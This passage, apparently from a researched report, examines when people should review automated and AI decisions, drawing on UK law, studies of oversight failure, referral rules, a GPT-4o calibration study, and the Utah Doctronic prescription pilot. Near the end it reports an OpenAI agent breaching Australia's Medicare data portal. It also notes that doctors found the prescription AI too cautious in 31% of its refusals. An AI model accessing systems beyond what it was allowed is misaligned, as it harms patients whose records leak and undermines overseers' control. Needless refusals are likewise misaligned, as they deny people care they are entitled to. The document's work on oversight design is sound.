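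In February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful involvement, and draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office already expects a person to consider each case.

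The Act also lets organisations make most significant automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The British agency could therefore let its software refuse the shift worker and involve a person only if he asks. As in the EU, the law doesn't require evidence that this person would notice the mistake in the worker's earnings.

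### Green's objection and the EDPS's list

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 laws and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restricted only decisions made "solely" by a machine, the weakest approach he found. Green argues that requiring human oversight is a flawed approach because most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He says the policies also make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system by promising that someone will supervise it, then let that person take the blame when it fails.

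The EDPS reached a similar diagnosis in 2025. Its report lists assumptions about oversight that organisations wrongly make, with a case for each:

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The system will hand over unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
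| Machine advice leaves human judgment unaffected | In a test with 27 radiologists, wrong AI suggestions significantly lowered their accuracy in reading mammograms |
| Reviewers have real authority | An algorithm gave about 40% of British students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted in 2020, and an outside advisory group had no power to change it |
| People and machines naturally complement each other | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override an automatic control, which contributed to two fatal crashes |

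The EDPS also says that human supervision does not by itself stop a decision from being automated. It says an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. The exam case fits Green's argument best, because even a careful reviewer of individual grades could not have changed the method that produced them.

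Green would move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates basic rights, doesn't suit the decision or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. If it planned to rely on reviewers, it would have to provide evidence that they are effective and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval. For the benefits agency, this would make the averaging rule public before anyone lost money because of it.

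Defenders of oversight can answer that it often fails because the overseer's job is badly designed. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected faulty scores when they had other information, and the law students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes when they could check its quotations quickly. Johann Laux accepted in 2023 that overseers are often unreliable and proposed building distrust of them into the system, for example by requiring them to justify decisions, limiting their terms and involving several people. His proposal is compatible with Green's, which allows human oversight where evidence supports it.

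Another reply is that human involvement has purposes other than finding errors. If the shift worker has a right to a hearing, the fact that reviewers catch few errors is a reason to improve the hearing rather than abolish it. Green's evidence is much stronger against officials who silently approve decisions than against a person who listens to an appeal, because the claimant can tell that person which fact the software got wrong.

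Green's proposal makes an agency justify the new algorithm but lets the existing human process continue without the same test. He also needs to count the errors caseworkers make while the algorithm is under review. If they decide 10,000 claims a year and get 10% wrong, while the software would get 2% wrong, delaying the software by a year leads to 800 extra wrong decisions. Public review should therefore compare the two systems using the same evidence. The agency can start collecting that evidence at once by recording what the software would decide while caseworkers continue to decide the claims.

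## Choosing which decisions a human should review

An agency can work out where it needs people by recording what its software would decide while caseworkers still decide the claims. Its options are no review, selective review (sending only some decisions to a person), review of every decision, and no automation.

### From calculation to procedure

The agency can choose in five steps:

1. Give the same random sample of claims to caseworkers alone, to the software alone and to caseworkers who see the software's answers. Have experienced staff establish the right answers, and count the errors separately for each group of claimants.
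2. Estimate the loss from each kind of error, including the part that falls on claimants, and mark the errors that nobody can undo.
3. Price a review, including waiting time and training.
4. Write down the reasons for human control that don't depend on accuracy, such as a claimant's interest in a hearing, along with any legal minimum.
5. Add up the cost of each option and choose the cheapest one that satisfies step 4. Repeat this after every major change to the software.

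The table applies step 5 to the benefits agency's 10,000 claims, using the error rates and costs from the earlier examples. Reviewers overturn 3% of correct decisions, and deciding a claim by hand costs $25. Half of the software's 200 errors are in claims from the 500 people with irregular earnings.

| Option | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Staff cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
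| Caseworkers decide the 500 irregular claims | 150 | $150,000 | $12,500 | $162,500 |
| Caseworkers review every decision | 394 | $394,000 | $50,000 | $444,000 |
| No automation | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $1,250,000 |

Step 4 can raise the cost of the cheapest option or rule it out. If the agency thinks it owes refused claimants a hearing, 400 hearings at $50 each would raise the cost of selective review to $182,500, excluding the cost of the appeals officers' own mistakes. Not automating makes sense if the software does worse than people and reviewers can't catch its errors, or if the decision calls for a person's moral judgement from the start.

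### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The agency could pick out people with irregular earnings because it had counted errors by group. Software that estimates its chance of error on each claim allows a finer choice. The engineer C. K. Chow developed the standard rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and analysed it further in 1970. A machine should reject a case, meaning that it hands the case to a person, when

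p·L > c

where p is the chance that the machine's decision is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong decision and c is the cost of referral. If a referral costs $25 and an error costs $1,000, the software should refer every claim that it has more than a 2.5% chance of getting wrong.

This assumes that the person gets the case right, or at least errs equally often on every case, so that the agency can include her mistakes in c. But caseworkers also find some claims harder than others. If h is the chance that the caseworker gets this particular claim wrong, the software should refer it only when

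p·L > c + h·L

Researchers call training a machine to make this comparison "learning to defer", a term that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in 2018. Three claims show why it matters:

| Claimant | Chance the software is wrong | Chance the caseworker is wrong | Expected loss, software decides | Expected loss, caseworker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried clerk | 1% | 5% | $10 | $75 |
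| Shift worker | 30% | 8% | $300 | $105 |
| Owner of a company abroad | 30% | 40% | $300 | $425 |

Chow's rule, with c at $25, leaves the clerk to the software and refers the other two, for a total expected loss of $540. Comparing the last two columns refers only the shift worker and lowers the total to $415. The caseworker's average accuracy would not have been enough to find this answer. If the agency assumed that she gets 10% of all claims wrong, a referral would seem to cost $125, and it would still send her the company owner. (That claim really needs a specialist.)

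To estimate h, the agency needs past claims for which it has the caseworker's decision and the right answer. If it has only referred difficult claims, it knows nothing about how she does on easy ones, so it should refer a few at random. The estimates go out of date as staff leave or get busier. If caseworkers can take only 300 referrals, the agency should send them the 300 claims with the largest gap between the two expected losses.

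### Poorly calibrated confidence

Both rules rely on p. A machine's confidence is well calibrated if about 5% of the decisions to which it gives a 5% chance of error are wrong. Suppose the software gives each irregular claim a 2% chance of error when the true rate is 20%. All of those claims fall below the 2.5% threshold, so the agency refers none of them and issues 100 wrong decisions. If the software instead gives ordinary claims a 5% chance of error when the true rate is 1%, the agency refers all 9,500 and spends $237,500 on claims that the software handles better than the agency's staff do.

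*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how easily the share of answers sent for human review can change without anyone intending it. The study had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. Accuracy, measured against human coders, stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%. But a hypothetical rule that flagged any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers for review, depending on the version.

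In the default version, the rule flagged 36% of the answers, and those it let through were 83.6% accurate, so the flagged answers would have included about 239 of the 365 errors. When the instructions told the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged 0.9% of the answers and let through about 372 of 378 errors. An agency that made this change would have seen almost the same overall accuracy but lost nearly all of its human review.

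The experiment is good evidence that an agency has to test its referral rule as a whole and retest it after every change. It doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because the score was the highest probability the model gave to any topic code at a single point in its output, and that point could come before the final answer when the model reasoned first. Also, no one reviewed the flagged answers.

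Comparing several versions of a model is not a safe substitute for a confidence score. On 191 questions, all eight versions agreed with one another but not with the human coders. A rule that referred questions for human review only when the versions disagreed would have referred none of these.

### AI flags for food-benefit errors

An AI system can point to the part of a case that looks wrong instead of scoring the whole case. In the November 2026 simulation of US food-benefit claims described earlier, Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of choosing what staff check before a payment goes out. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks the claims and staff search the riskiest ones. In flagged-only review, an AI system reads every file and staff check the discrepancies it flags, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip. In combined review, staff check the flags first and then search claims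 without any.

The simulation uses errors that government auditors found in real claims from the 2024 financial year. No AI system read any files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in them, that 80% of its flags would be real, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real ones. Of the 48 mainland states and Washington, D.C., 27 started at or above the 6% legal threshold mentioned earlier. Risk-based review brought 25 of the 27 below 6%. The other two methods depended on how many flagged errors the reviewers corrected:

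| Real flagged errors that reviewers correct | Below 6% with flagged-only review | Below 6% with combined review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave six jurisdictions above the threshold if they checked only flags, because the AI can't detect income that a claimant never reported. In Massachusetts, reviewers checked every flag and the error rate was still too high. Changing which kinds of error the AI could detect made the flagged-only result vary from 14 to 27, a much wider range than changing the reviewers' success rate did. Combined review catches some of the errors the AI can't detect because reviewers also search unflagged claims. But they don't search the rest of a flagged claim, so if they miss an error when checking the flag, it remains.

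Real states would probably do less well. The simulation chooses the best set of checks for each state with hindsight, and its starting error rates are mostly lower than the official ones. It also doesn't measure wrongful refusals or the delay while claimants look for more documents.

### Control before and after the decision

People can also control a system by setting limits in advance instead of reviewing each decision. Limits add almost no work per case and aren't affected by reviewer fatigue, but they cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. The benefits agency could let its software pay people with irregular earnings but never refuse them. In Legion Health's Utah trial of AI prescription renewals, the system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

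Approving a plan lets a person make one decision that covers many steps. Users often reject coding agents' plans, but that doesn't prove they catch the faulty ones. Random audits can reveal errors that the referral rule wasn't designed to catch, such as a new type of mistake among the 9,500 unreviewed claims, which more careful review of the referred claims would miss. Appeals cost money only when someone objects, but few people appeal against a payment they should not have received, and an appeal corrects a mistake only after the harm has begun.

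### Withdrawing review in stages

An agency can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, an AI service that has renewed prescriptions there since January 2026 for $4 each. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) restricts the AI to a fixed list of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, and excludes controlled substances. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any stage.

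The first stage is longer than that suggests. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before it can move on. This is sensible because an AI that renews cholesterol drugs safely may still do badly with antidepressants. By the earlier audit rule, 250 checks without an error show that the error rate in a class is no higher than about 1.2%. But the agreement sets no score that the AI must reach before doctors step back, so in principle it could advance just by completing enough renewals.

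In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every prescription refill.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In 97% of cases, at least one of two doctors agreed. The second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

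Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases using the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI had not asked about. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who found no public sign that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, although some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. The researchers point out that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

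By the end of September, Doctronic had received 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI in 13 cases with safety concerns, or at least one in every 178 requests. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two of the nine drug classes can have reached it.

Almost all of the pilot's evidence is therefore about an AI under close supervision. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the results.

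It is also unclear how closely doctors will watch the second stage. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases, not of all 1,000. Finding no errors in 100 cases would show only that the error rate is below about 3%. Before it sees any data, a state that withdraws review in stages should set the sample, the pass mark and the result that would bring back full review.

### Rare and irreversible harm

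In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Someone who counted only the direct effects would see little reason to have a person approve such actions.

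Suppose a company's agent asks to connect to outside systems 500 times a month, and a person reviews each request at a cost of $5. The company estimates that without review, the chance of a serious breach is 1 in 5,000 each month. A breach would cost $10 million, and the reviewer would stop half of them. Review then saves an average of $1,000 a month, which is less than the $2,500 it costs.

Requiring approval may still be the right choice, because the company can't know that the chance of a breach is so small. Even if the true chance were 8% a month, the company would have a 5% chance of going three years without a breach. If the monthly chance were 1%, approval would save $50,000 a month. The company can also drop an unnecessary approval step once it has better evidence, but nobody can make leaked health records private again. Much of the loss from a breach would fall on patients, who had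 no say in whether to use the agent.

This justifies requiring approval for a narrow class of actions. If the agent takes 200,000 actions a month, approving all of them would cost $1 million, and only one prompt in 400 would concern an outside connection. The approver would probably soon stop reading the prompts. The company could also block outside connections by default and have a person review only the exceptions. A three-month delay in telling the government calls for a duty to report, because neither measure would shorten it.

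### Two published frameworks

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) advises government agencies on whether to automate a task at all. An agency should first have enough money and expertise, a goal precise enough to express in mathematics, and plenty of data that fit the people affected. It should then ask whether automation would do the task better than the existing process, treat the people who use it better and have better effects on society. The Postal Service might accept a few more sorting errors to save a lot of money, but an agency that looks for safety risks on oil rigs should not make the same trade. The higher the stakes and the less a person decides, the more the agency must do to justify the system, for example by testing it alongside staff and publishing the results.

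The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton considers who should prevail when a person and a machine disagree, and argues that it should not always be the person. It describes five arrangements for companies:

| Arrangement | Where it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine ranks and a person selects | The final choice is complex and people expect a human to make it | Job interviews |
| The machine acts and a person can reverse it | Delay is harmful and mistakes are easy to undo | Blocking a credit card |
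| The machine prevails | The person may be impaired, and a human mistake would be far worse | Stopping a lorry whose driver is asleep |
| Either one can trigger action | Missing a case is much worse than a false alarm | Biopsy of a suspicious mole |
| Each checks the other | Both kinds of error are costly | Mammograms |

The biopsy example shows that how a doctor's and a machine's decisions are combined matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and the doctor and the machine each catch 90% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless moles. Either one alone would miss 2 cancers and order 98 unnecessary biopsies. If either can order a biopsy and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 cancers and order about 186 unnecessary biopsies. Total errors nearly double, but this is still better than relying on one alone if missing a cancer is more than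 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Coglianese and Lai are more useful for deciding whether to automate, because they require a comparison with the existing process, but comparing the machine with the staff doesn't show how the two perform together. Debevoise & Plimpton address this but don't ask a company to measure its own reviewers, so a company could choose a sensible arrangement and staff it with people who miss most errors. Coglianese and Lai's requirement for plenty of data is also out of date, since Yorke's default version of GPT-4o sorted the questions with only six worked examples. An agency using such a model may need little data to build its system, but it still needs enough to test the system on each group of claimants.
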